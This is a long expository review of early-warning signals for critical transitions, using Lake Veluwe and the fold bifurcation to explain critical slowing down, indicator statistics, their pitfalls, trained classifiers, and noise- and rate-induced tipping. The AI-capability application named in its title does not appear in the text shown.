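# Early-warning signals of critical transitions: theory, track record and application to AI capability thresholds

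## What is a critical transition, and why might it give warning?

A critical transition is an abrupt, self-reinforcing shift from one state to another that happens when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while more and more sewage and fertiliser drain into it, then quickly turn green and murky and stay that way. Scientists have offered the same kind of explanation for the loss of the Sahara's vegetation between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, collapsing fish stocks, epileptic seizures and market crashes. Such shifts are hard to foresee because the system may look much the same until just before it jumps. Early-warning signals are statistics that should change in a known direction as a system nears a threshold, because near many thresholds the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which alters how its measurements fluctuate.

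### A lake with two states

Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, covers 3,050 hectares and averages only 1.5 metres deep. In its early years, meadows of stoneworts (large, plant-like algae) grew on the bed, and the bottom was visible even in summer. Then phosphorus entered the lake from sewage works and streams draining farmland. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the plant-dominated state disappeared in the late 1960s, when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and year-round blooms of cyanobacteria took over. In 1979 the phosphorus load fell from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake a year to about 1. The algae declined promptly, but the water did not clear. The whole lake became clear again only in 1996, and the plants came back at less than 0.10 milligrams per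 litre, less than half the concentration at which they had vanished.

The state of the lake is its condition at a given moment, measured, for example, by the cloudiness of the water or the area covered by plants. An equilibrium is a state in which the forces for change balance, and it is stable if the lake returns to it after a small disturbance. Weather and seasons keep changing a real lake, so in practice a stable state is a range within which the lake varies.

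The phosphorus load is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that moves the lake towards its threshold. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, require that such a condition come from outside the system, or at least change much more slowly than the system does. Only the relative speed matters. The Sahara's vegetation may have taken a century to collapse, which is still fast beside the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it. (The concentration of phosphorus in the water, which is what the Veluwe figures give, meets the requirement less well than the load does, since plants and sediment also take up and release phosphorus.)

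Two states are possible at the same load because of positive feedback, in which a change brings about more of itself. Water plants hold the sediment down, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. This clears the water, which lets more light reach the plants. Without plants, wind and bottom-feeding fish such as bream stir up the mud, and the murky water keeps new plants from establishing themselves. In Lake Veluwe after 1979, suspended matter of this sort replaced algae as the main thing blocking the light.

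In 1993, Marten Scheffer and co-workers proposed a lake model that produces an abrupt jump from three assumptions: nutrients make water more turbid, plants make it less turbid, and plants disappear above some critical turbidity. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose turbidity is 100 times the phosphorus concentration in a bare lake and 50 times in a planted one, and plants die when turbidity exceeds 10. At a concentration of 0.15, a planted lake has a turbidity of 7.5 and keeps its plants. A bare lake at the same concentration has a turbidity of 15, which is too high for plants to return. Both states sustain themselves, and which one the lake is in depends on its history. If phosphorus rises above 0.20, the planted lake loses all its plants, which doubles its turbidity. Lowering phosphorus to 0.19 does not bring the plants back, because the bare lake still has a turbidity of 19.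 Phosphorus has to fall below 0.10 before plants can return. This gap between the level at which plants are lost and the level at which they can return is called hysteresis.

Ecologists often draw the situation as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each stable state. The ridge between them is an unstable equilibrium, where a balanced ball would stay until the slightest push sent it down one side. Changing the control parameter reshapes the landscape. As phosphorus rises, the clear-water valley shrinks, and its floor and the ridge move closer together until they meet and disappear. The ball then rolls into the other valley. A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which the number or stability of a system's states changes. In a fold bifurcation, a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

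Lake Veluwe fits the theory rather well, with some reservations. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that any system shows something like hysteresis unless it responds much faster than the control parameter changes, and the stoneworts needed years to build up a stock of spores and spread. Ibelings and colleagues had to reconstruct the plant cover of the early 1960s from counts of plant-eating birds, and they concede that field data alone cannot establish cause and effect. For some years, clear water over the plants also lay beside turbid water in the deeper parts, which a model of a single well-mixed lake leaves out.

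Experiments give firmer evidence. Scheffer and Carpenter describe a turbid English gravel pit where a temporary reduction in the fish stock made the water clear for a long time, as one would expect if a single push can carry the ball over the ridge. Even then, it can take years to see whether the change will last. After a similar intervention, the Dutch Lake Zwemlust stayed clear for six years before it began to become turbid again.

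### Why recovery slows

After a storm clouds a clear lake, mud settles, plants recover, and the water returns towards its usual clarity. A feedback works against this recovery, because cloudier water means fewer plants and fewer plants mean cloudier water. At low phosphorus, the restoring processes are much stronger than the feedback. As phosphorus rises, the feedback strengthens relative to them, the net pull back to equilibrium weakens, and the lake takes longer to recover from the same storm. This lengthening of recovery is called critical slowing down. At the bifurcation, the feedback cancels the restoring processes. In the landscape picture, the valley floor has become nearly flat, and the ball creeps back as if through syrup, without swinging.

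Researchers don't need to disturb the lake to see this effect, because the weather does so constantly. If storms come once a month and the lake recovers in a week, it has recovered from each storm before the next one arrives. If recovery takes three months, the effects of several storms accumulate. Measurements of the water's clarity then fluctuate more widely, so their variance rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements. The average clarity may hardly change.

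In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel proved that a system takes longer to return to equilibrium as it nears a threshold, and that this increase follows the same law whatever the details of the model. Wissel suggested measuring return times and extrapolating them to locate the threshold, and preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, agreed with the theory. Interest grew only about twenty years later, in part through climate research. In 2003 Thomas Kleinen, Hermann Held and a colleague proposed looking for approaching thresholds in the frequency spectrum of ocean fluctuations, and in 2004 Held and Kleinen showed that autocorrelation rises near a bifurcation in a model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

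Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) made the subject popular with a review in *Nature*, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that lakes, climate, brains and markets might all show the same signals, because systems close to a bifurcation behave alike however much they differ otherwise. They cited a rise in autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes of the distant past, and a rise in the variance of brain recordings minutes before an epileptic seizure. A generic signal is attractive because nobody has a model of the brain or the climate good enough to compute where its thresholds lie, and the signal would not require one. But most of the support in 2009 came from simple models, as they acknowledged.

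Researchers soon applied these signals to real data. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that did so. About 68 per cent reported success and 3 per cent failure, with the rest mixed or inconclusive. Dakos and colleagues advise against treating the success rate as reliable, because many of the studies examined transitions already known to have happened, many used simple or tightly controlled laboratory systems, and journals prefer positive results.

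### Abrupt changes of other kinds

A regime shift is any large, abrupt and lasting change of state, whatever its cause. Critical transitions are one kind, and a jump in a record does not show which kind occurred. If a new sewage works had tripled Lake Veluwe's phosphorus load overnight, the water might have turned turbid just as suddenly without a bifurcation, because the cause was sudden. A lake can also respond steeply but reversibly around some concentration, with one state at every load and no hysteresis. In noise-induced tipping, a violent storm might tear out the plants and tip the lake while phosphorus is still well below the threshold. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow, though a slower change of the same size would not tip it.

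The distinction matters because slowing down occurs as a system gradually approaches a bifurcation, so a transition without that approach may produce no signal to detect.

The literature uses "critical transition" loosely. Scheffer and colleagues apply it to any fundamental shift at a bifurcation, including a shift from a steady state to cycles. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reserves it for jumps between alternative stable states that occur as changing conditions wear down resilience, the capacity to absorb a disturbance without tipping. The narrower sense is more useful to a lake manager because it implies that returning conditions to their level just before the jump may not restore the lake.

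### Counting the errors

A false positive is a warning with no transition after it, and a false negative is a transition with no warning before it. Anyone who uses a statistic as an alarm has to choose how large a rise should trigger it. A lower threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives.

To compare indicators without fixing that level, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that an indicator ranks a random case that will tip above a random case that will not. For example, a measure of rising variance might be 0.8 and 0.4 in two lakes that later turn turbid, and 0.5 and 0.1 in two that stay clear. There are four ways to pair a lake that tips with one that doesn't. The measure is higher for the lake that tips in three of those pairs and lower in one (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure well below 0.5 means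 that the indicator tends to rank the cases backwards.

A signal with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUC does not account for the base rate, which is how common the event is among the cases watched. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes will tip in the coming decade, and a signal appears in 80 per cent of the lakes that tip and 10 per cent of those that do not. It flags 16 lakes that will tip and 98 that will not, so a flagged lake has only a 14 per cent chance of tipping. If half the lakes were going to tip, a flagged lake would have an 89 per cent chance. Confusing the chance of a signal given a transition with the chance of a transition given a signal is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and it is an easy mistake to make when a study examines only systems already known to have tipped.

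Lead time, finally, is the interval between the warning and the event. The lead time needed depends on how long the remedy takes. A week might be enough for a patient who can take a drug, but not for a water authority that has to rebuild its treatment plants. Even a correct signal doesn't show when the transition will happen, because a chance disturbance can tip a weakened system well before it reaches the bifurcation.

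### Three tests

In a November 2026 paper on honeybee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues separate three requirements that earlier work often conflated. The requirements apply equally well to a lake, an ocean current or a stock market.

The first is dynamical plausibility, meaning whether the system can undergo the kind of transition that slowing down should precede. The presence of a positive feedback doesn't settle this, because only a sufficiently strong one creates two stable states. For example, a lake may respond to nutrients with a jump or a smooth decline, depending on its depth.

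The signal must also be detectable. It may exist in the lake but not show up in the data because the record is too short, the sampling is too sparse, or the instrument measures something only loosely related to the state that matters. Monitoring teams sampled the water of Lake Veluwe once a month. If the water recovered from a storm in two days when the lake was far from the threshold and in six days when it was close, monthly samples would show almost no sign of the slower recovery. Seasonal swings and measurement noise can also hide a real trend or produce a spurious one.

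The last requirement is predictive utility, meaning that the signal separates systems that will tip from those that will not, early enough to act. Testing this requires a comparison group, which a study of one famous collapse lacks. In the beehives, variance and autocorrelation often rose as theory predicts, but these increases did little to distinguish the colonies that died from those that survived.

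Proverbio and colleagues add that a signal should provide information beyond what ordinary changes in the system's state already show. Lake Veluwe shows how demanding this requirement is. Plant cover and water clarity had already fallen a good deal in the last years before the plants disappeared, so a warning from rising variance would have had to come earlier or be more reliable than those visible declines.

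## How are the warning signals derived and measured?

The two main signals, rising variance and rising lag-1 autocorrelation, follow from a short calculation about a system that small random disturbances keep pushing away from equilibrium. Measuring them in real data is harder because the analyst has to decide how to remove slow trends, how many observations to use for each estimate and how large a rise to take seriously. These choices can change the result.

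### From recovery rate to fluctuations

Let x be the state of a system whose rate of change depends on x, so that dx/dt = f(x). At an equilibrium, x*, the rate is zero. A small deviation from it, y = x − x*, changes at a rate close to y times the slope of f at x*, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. This approximation is called linearisation. At a stable equilibrium the slope is negative, and writing it as −λ gives dy/dt = −λy, so the deviation decays as exp(−λt). The recovery rate is λ, and the recovery time is 1/λ, after which about 37 per cent of the deviation remains. At a fold bifurcation λ reaches zero.

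The usual model of recovery under random disturbances is dy = −λy dt + σ dW, where dW is white noise, a stream of independent random pushes, and σ is its strength. In each unit of time, the noise adds σ² to the variance of y. Recovery removes variance at a rate of 2λ times its current value (the 2 arises because variance is an average of squared deviations). The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2λ), so halving the recovery rate doubles the variance.

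Suppose someone measures the system at intervals of Δt. Each deviation is the previous one multiplied by exp(−λΔt), plus a fresh random amount from the noise in between. The multiplier is the lag-1 autocorrelation, and the series is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, point out that the formula can be inverted, so an autocorrelation φ estimated from data gives a recovery rate of −ln(φ)/Δt.

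The noise strength appears in the formula for variance but not in the formula for autocorrelation. Stronger storms would make a lake's clarity vary more without making successive measurements more alike, which is a good reason to calculate both.

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the derivation assumes a stable equilibrium that drifts slowly and steadily towards a bifurcation, weak noise that is uncorrelated over time, and measurements frequent and accurate enough to reveal the recovery rate. If one of these assumptions fails, the signals may not appear, or may appear for another reason, and it is often unclear how to check whether the assumptions hold.

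### The fold in numbers

The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation is dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the control parameter. For positive μ it has a stable equilibrium at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. The slope of μ − x² is −2x, so the recovery rate at the stable equilibrium is λ = 2√μ. As μ falls to zero the two equilibria meet and disappear. With a noise strength of 0.05 and one measurement per unit of time, the formulas give these values:

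| μ | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0013 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.0063 |

Much of the rise in variance comes close to the threshold. When μ has covered three-quarters of the distance from 1 to the threshold, the variance has only doubled. It reaches ten times its starting value only after μ has covered 99 per cent of the distance. If μ falls at a steady rate, little time remains to act by the time the signal is clearest.

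The bottom row is also the hardest to observe. Noise of this strength would take about 80,000 time units on average to push the state past the unstable equilibrium at μ = 0.04, but only about 100 at μ = 0.01. A system that close to the fold would probably tip before anyone could collect enough measurements to estimate its variance well, and the straight-line approximation behind the formulas is also poor there.

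The interval between measurements also matters. With one measurement every 5 time units, the four autocorrelations would be about 0, 0.01, 0.14 and 0.37, so the first half of the table would show almost no change. With 100 measurements per time unit, all four would be between 0.98 and 1, and small measurement errors could hide the trend.

The average state also falls, from 1 in the top row to 0.1 in the bottom row. The variance in this equation is σ²/(4x*). Anyone who knew the equation and the noise strength could therefore work out the distance to the fold from the average alone, but nobody has such an equation for a real lake or ocean.

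### From a record to a trend

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the procedure that most later studies follow. It demonstrates the procedure on a simulated resource, such as pasture, under grazing pressure that rose steadily over 1,000 time steps. The model has a fold at a grazing rate of about 2.60, and the resource collapsed at around step 970. The paper discards the data after that point because including the jump would inflate the variance.

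They then removed the slow decline in the average, a step known as detrending. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which produces a smooth curve. Subtracting this curve from the data leaves the fluctuations around it. The filter's bandwidth, which sets how far the averaging reaches, was 10 per cent of the record.

The next step was to calculate autocorrelation, standard deviation (the square root of variance) and skewness within a rolling window. The window covered 485 points, half the record, and moved forward one point at a time, so each indicator became a series with one value per window. An expanding window keeps its starting point and grows as data arrive. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that expanding windows give steadier estimates but that old observations dilute a late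 change. They conclude that rolling windows generally do better when a transition is near.

Kendall's τ measures how consistently the indicator rises. Across all pairs of values, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. If an indicator takes the values 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has a τ of 1. In the grazing simulation, autocorrelation had a τ of 0.94 after detrending.

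A high τ can arise by chance, so the last step is to compare it with values from surrogate data, which are artificial series that resemble the record but have no approaching transition. Dakos and colleagues fitted a stationary linear model to the detrended data, used it to generate 1,000 series of the same length, and calculated τ for each. At most one of the 1,000 series matched the observed trend in autocorrelation, while 7.3 per cent matched the trend in standard deviation and 80 per cent matched the trend in skewness. The usual criterion for significance is 5 per cent, so only autocorrelation showed a clearly significant trend, even though the record had 970 evenly spaced observations and the system was known to be approaching a fold.

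The choice of surrogate also matters. *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems* (George, Kachhara and Ambika, 2021) describes several kinds. Shuffling the observations preserves their distribution but destroys their order. Simulated AR(1) series keep the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the original, and a third kind keeps its frequencies but scrambles their timing. Shuffled data are often too easy a comparison, because shuffling removes the autocorrelation that almost any natural record has.

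A significant result means only that a process without a trend would rarely produce such a τ. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) point out in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* that a p-value of 0.1 per cent in the surrogate test does not mean a transition is 99.9 per cent likely.

### How the choices change the answer

Detrending can remove too little or too much. If the average in the fold example drifts steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 within one window and nobody removes the drift, it adds 0.0075 to the variance, more than twice the variance of the fluctuations at the end of the window. But a filter with too short a bandwidth removes the fluctuations along with the trend. When Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with different bandwidths, some of the shortest turned the rise in standard deviation into a fall, though the trend in autocorrelation stayed positive at every bandwidth.

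The length of the window affects how large τ can become by chance. Two neighbouring windows of 485 points share 484 of them, so their estimates are nearly identical, and a chance rise persists for a long stretch of the indicator series. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in 400 simulations of a similar harvesting model with its control parameter held constant, so that no transition was approaching. Long windows still produced large positive and negative values of τ. A value that exceeded 90 per cent of the results when windows covered 5 per cent of the record exceeded only 60 per cent when they covered half of it. A fixed cut-off for τ therefore gives different false-alarm rates in studies that use different window lengths.

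Chen and colleagues recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which widens the range of τ expected by chance to allow for correlation between successive values of the indicator. It needs no surrogates and runs much faster than the surrogate method. The two methods agreed well in their simulations, which covered only a simple system with well-behaved noise for this comparison.

With short records, the choice of window length can even reverse an indicator's trend. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers sampled their populations every three days and looked for trends over the 60 days before an expected bifurcation. Windows of six and 15 days gave somewhat similar results, but 30-day windows often gave indicators that fell over time. A 15-day window held only about five samples, so none of these estimates can have been precise.

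### How much data a trend needs

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations in each window. With 50 observations per window, the sampling-error formulas that George and colleagues collect give a standard error of about 0.14 for an autocorrelation of 0.37 and about 0.11 for one of 0.67. The difference between these two values, which are in the second and third rows of the fold table, is only about 1.7 times its own standard error, too little for a confident conclusion from two separate windows. With 100 observations per window, the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error.

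The slowing down that raises variance near a threshold also makes the variance harder to estimate, because successive measurements become more alike and each adds less new information. A hundred independent measurements would estimate the variance to within about 14 per cent. At an autocorrelation of 0.82, a hundred measurements carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the error grows to roughly a third.

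Chen and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by simulating 400 series in which the harvesting rate rose from 0.6 to 1.1. They thinned each series from 20,000 observations to 2,000, 200 and 100, and detrended the results. With 2,000 or more observations, τ for variance was mostly positive, as it should be. With 200 or fewer, its distribution was almost symmetric around zero, so variance was useless as an indicator.

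This doesn't make 200 a universal minimum. The model's threshold is at 2.60, so the simulated systems were still far from it, and thinning also lengthened the gaps between observations. Dakos and colleagues had a strong result with 970 observations partly because their record ran right up to the collapse. Warning earlier means detecting a smaller change in recovery rate, which takes more data. Sampling a lake monthly for 20 years yields 240 observations, which is too few to count as a long record for this purpose, although it would be one in ecology.

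### Asymmetry and flickering

Near a fold, the pull back to equilibrium is weaker on the side facing the threshold, a difference the formulas so far leave out. In the example with μ = 0.04, the equilibrium is at 0.2. A state 0.1 above it returns at a rate of 0.05, and a state 0.1 below it at a rate of only 0.03. Excursions towards the threshold therefore last longer, and the distribution of measurements becomes lopsided. Skewness, which measures this asymmetry, can rise or fall depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the present one.

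In principle, skewness also hints at which way the system may tip. But it depends on cubed deviations, so a few extreme values dominate it, and its standard error with 50 independent observations is about 0.33. The weak result in the grazing simulation is therefore unsurprising.

Flickering occurs when noise is strong enough to push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. A lake might turn turbid for a few weeks, clear, and turn turbid again. Dakos and colleagues simulated this by raising the noise in their grazing model and lengthening the run to 10,000 steps. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because by then the resource spent most of its time in the depleted state. Someone who started watching then and looked only for rising variance would have missed the transition.

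Statistical methods for detecting flickering test for two clusters of values or fit separate models to the two states. They give evidence that a second state exists, which slowing down alone can't provide. But a flickering system has already jumped between the states several times, so Dakos and colleagues hesitate to call these methods early warnings.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a neural network to recognise flickering. In half of their test simulations, the system switched between states. In the other half, it stayed in one state while the noise grew stronger and then weaker. Variance rises in both cases, and its AUC for telling them apart was close to 0.5, or chance, in most of the six models tested. The network did much better in all six. Of five real records, it detected flickering in two series of dormouse body temperature before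 hibernation and in an Ethiopian climate record. It missed flickering in two other dormouse series, where the spacing of the temperature spikes differed from anything in the simulated training data.

### Many places and many variables

A single snapshot of many places can partly replace a long record. If 10,000 patches of grassland face similar conditions, the variance among them at one moment behaves much like the variance of one patch over time. Neighbouring patches also become more alike near a threshold, because a disturbance has longer to spread before it dies out. Moran's I measures this similarity as the correlation between each patch and its neighbours. One satellite image a year might therefore be enough, whereas a time series would need hundreds of observations under nearly constant conditions.

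However, real places also differ for reasons unrelated to any threshold. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) studies networks whose members, or nodes, have different numbers of connections and so settle at different equilibrium values. The expected variance across nodes then has two parts. One comes from the differences in equilibrium, stays finite and may even shrink as the threshold approaches. The other comes from fluctuations and usually grows as 1/λ, like the variance of a single series. Subtracting each node's value, measured when the system was still far from the threshold, helps isolate the second part.

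Masuda finds that neither skewness nor Moran's I changes in the same direction on all networks. In simulations on networks of 29 to 4,941 nodes, the largest being the US power grid, the same indicator on the same network sometimes rose under one kind of stress and fell under another. It is therefore reasonable to look for a rise in Moran's I in a uniform grassland, but not in a power grid.

Near a fold, a system with many variables usually slows along only one combination of them. In a lake, this might be fewer plants, more algae and fewer large grazing animals. A variable that plays little part in the combination will show little slowing, so analysts track multivariate indicators. One is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of variables fluctuates together. This eigenvalue is the variance along the combination that fluctuates most. Another indicator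 is the autocorrelation of that combination. Analysts do not have to guess beforehand which species or instrument will reveal the slowing, but ten variables already involve 55 variances and covariances, so the amount of data needed grows quickly.

Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, compared spatial and multivariate indicators with ordinary ones computed from the spatial average. They used two models of constricting airways in asthma, a harvesting model, and vegetation data from the Serengeti, and ran each model 100 times. The spatial and multivariate indicators generally had stronger and more robust trends, but the best indicator varied between systems, even between the two models of the same airways. They judged the indicators mainly by the size of τ, which does not measure how often an indicator would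 raise a false alarm.

### Classifiers trained on simulations

All the indicators above reduce a record to one or two statistics chosen in advance on theoretical grounds. A classifier instead learns from examples which patterns precede a transition. Real examples are far too scarce to train one, so researchers simulate them using random equations. If the signals are as generic as the theory suggests, a network trained on these simulations might also detect them in data from a real system, such as a lake.

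Thomas Bury and co-workers published the best-known classifier of this kind in 2021. According to George and colleagues, Bury's team generated random two-variable systems, with equations containing terms up to the third power, located the bifurcations in each, and simulated noisy series leading up to them. They used these series to train a neural network with convolutional layers, which pick out short local patterns, and long short-term memory layers, which carry information along the series. The network outputs four probabilities, for a fold, a transcritical bifurcation (two equilibria meet and exchange stability), a Hopf bifurcation (a steady state gives way to cycles) and no bifurcation. It generally had a higher AUC than variance or autocorrelation, both in models not used in training and in records from Mediterranean sediments, ice cores and a laboratory system prone to sound-driven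 oscillations. It also usually identified the type of bifurcation correctly, which neither variance nor autocorrelation can do on its own.

EWSNet has a similar architecture but was trained on nine established models from several fields. George and colleagues report high accuracy on simulated and some real series, but this may not carry over to lakes with short, noisy records. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning (2023)* extends the method to systems that change in steps, such as a beating heart, and applies it to data from clusters of chick heart cells. Dylewsky and Bury (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, took the idea of universality furthest by training a network only on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They report considerable success on real and simulated climate systems.

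It is hard to tell which features of a series produce a given output from these classifiers. George and colleagues warn that a network may depend on traces left by the detrending method its makers used, so a different filter could spoil the result. A network trained on equal numbers of tipping and stable series will also give probabilities of a transition that are far too high where transitions are rare, unless someone corrects them for the base rate.

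*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most recent successor, TipPFN, which is designed to depend less on one set of training examples. The researchers embedded fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations in randomly generated networks of other variables and trained the model on about a million prediction tasks. Users can supply up to three earlier series from the same system, some of which may have tipped, and the model adjusts its prediction to them without further training. It estimates the distance to the bifurcation on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold), with an uncertainty range.

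In tests on 14 realistic or real systems from climate, engineering and biology, TipPFN gave earlier and more accurate warnings than the classical indicators, the Bury classifier and two other trained networks. Its training data contained only transitions at bifurcations, yet it also worked on some models with rate-induced tipping. But the distance it estimates is relative to the range of conditions in each simulation, so a lake manager could not convert a value of 0.3 into kilograms of phosphorus or a number of years.

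### A forecast from variance alone

A simpler method directly uses the mathematics of the fold. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) starts from the observation that a high τ shows only that variance rises steadily, whereas theory predicts that the rise accelerates. Variance grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold near a fold, and as one over the distance itself near several other common bifurcations.

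The method, called TIPMOC, fits a straight line and the curve a(c − u)^(−γ) + b to the variance at successive values of the control parameter u, where a, b, c and γ are constants to estimate. The second curve goes to infinity at u = c, so c is the predicted threshold. After each new observation, the program compares the two fits with a score that penalises extra constants. It raises an alarm when the second curve scores better by a wide margin three times in a row.

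Masuda simulated seven set-ups with an approaching bifurcation 100 times each, and TIPMOC gave an alarm in 93 to 100 of the runs for each set-up. It gave no alarms in 200 simulations without an approaching bifurcation. Half of those 200 contained only noise that gradually grew stronger. Their average τ of the variance was 0.87, higher than in any of the seven set-ups approaching a bifurcation, so ranking by τ alone would have put them at the highest risk.

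Predicting the threshold's location was much harder. Masuda counted an estimate as close if it missed by no more than a tenth of the distance between the starting point and the threshold. Between 21 and 91 per cent of estimates met this standard, depending on the system. In the set-up that Masuda examined in most detail, the estimates from the earliest alarms were the least accurate, falling well below the true threshold.

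TIPMOC also needs more data than its reliance on variance alone suggests. The simulations supplied 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter, as many as 5,000 in all, and the user has to know those values. That is feasible in a laboratory, where an experimenter sets the parameter, but few lakes have such a record. The comparison with a straight line also rules out only a steady rise in variance, so variance that accelerated for some other reason could presumably still trigger a warning.

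## Which transitions come without warning, and what else can mimic a signal?

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume slow drift towards a bifurcation, weak and steady noise, and a measured variable whose recovery slows as the bifurcation approaches. Thompson and Sieber (2010) point out in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* that the assumption of slow drift always fails very close to a fold, because the recovery rate falls to zero there while the drift continues.

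In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sort abrupt shifts by cause into bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, and point out that a real shift may combine them. In *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) add sudden outside shocks and displacements of the system's state that carry it across the boundary between two stable states, for five types in total. Even some bifurcations occur without critical slowing down.

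### When noise causes the jump

Noise can push the ball over the ridge while its valley is still deep. Herbert and Bouchet (2017), in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation*, use a standard formula for how often this happens. For the fold equation dx/dt = μ − x² with noise of strength σ, the escape rate per unit of time is

(√μ/π) exp(−8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²)).

The average wait is one divided by this rate. The formula holds while the ridge, which stands (4/3)μ^(3/2) above the valley floor, is high compared with the noise. Because the height appears in the exponent, a modest change in the noise changes the wait greatly. With μ fixed at 0.25, the average wait is about 26,000 time units at a noise strength of 0.2 and about 255 at 0.3. In both cases the conditions do not change, so the recovery rate stays at 1 and the lag-1 autocorrelation at about 0.37 until the system jumps,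 and there is no trend to detect.

If μ also falls at a steady speed v, summing the escape rate along the way gives the chance that the system is still in its valley when μ reaches a value m:

exp[−(σ²/(4πv)) exp(−8m^(3/2)/(3σ²))].

Thompson and Sieber compared this kind of calculation with simulations and found it accurate for slow drift. The table gives its results for a μ that falls from 1 to 0 over 25,000 time units. The lag-1 autocorrelation starts at 0.14 in every row.

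| Noise strength | μ when half the systems have jumped | Lag-1 autocorrelation by then | Variance relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.78 | 8.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.63 | 4.3 times |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.7 times |

In the last row, half the systems jump before μ has covered 70 per cent of the distance to the fold. By then autocorrelation has risen by 0.18, about the standard error when comparing two windows of 50 observations.

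Slow drift keeps the system close to equilibrium, as the derivation requires, but it also gives the noise more time to cause a jump. Herbert and Bouchet show that the balance depends on a single number, σ²/(2v) in the notation used here. When it exceeds about 4, the average escape comes before the bifurcation. With a noise strength σ = 0.05, this happens when μ takes longer than about 3,200 time units to fall from 1 to 0. The jump is still easier to predict than under constant conditions, because escapes cluster around a particular value of μ.

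In the fold equation the valley becomes shallower and flatter together, so slowing down is a reasonable guide to the risk of a jump. In other landscapes, one change can happen without the other. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats recovery within a valley and escape from it as distinct properties, and concludes that a rising risk of escape need not show up as slowing down. For example, a valley that becomes half as wide but keeps the same curvature at its floor is a quarter as deep. If the ridge's height falls from 12 to 3 times σ²/2, a jump becomes about 8,000 times as likely per unit of time, but the recovery rate does not change.

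If the valley narrowed further, recovery would become faster. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) proposes using this speeding up as a warning of chance-driven shifts. But an analyst would have to know which kind of landscape the system has to tell whether rising or falling autocorrelation is the bad sign.

### When conditions change too fast

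In rate-induced tipping, the landscape can move without changing shape. The ball lags behind the valley floor, and if the landscape moves fast enough, the ridge overtakes the ball. Let c be the position of the landscape in the equation dx/dt = μ − (x − c)². The recovery rate at the valley floor is 2√μ for every value of c. If c increases at speed r, the distance y = x − c changes according to dy/dt = (μ − r) − y², which is the fold equation with μ − r in place of μ. Ashwin and colleagues use a mirror image of this example to show that the system keeps up while r is below μ and tips when r is above μ, even though a stable equilibrium exists at every moment.

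*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) mentions peat soil as a possible case of rate-induced tipping. In one model, peat has a stable state at every fixed temperature, but warming faster than a critical rate makes it release a burst of carbon.

Some slowing down is possible because the lagging ball obeys a fold equation of its own. Ritchie and Sieber simulated a landscape that moved three units along a smooth ramp, at a speed about 6 per cent below the critical one, with noise to trigger the escape. When the landscape was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise and variance had barely changed. Both rose before the most likely moment of escape, which came about 1.5 time units later, only three times the system's initial recovery time. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution, whereas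 an observer would have to estimate them from a single record.

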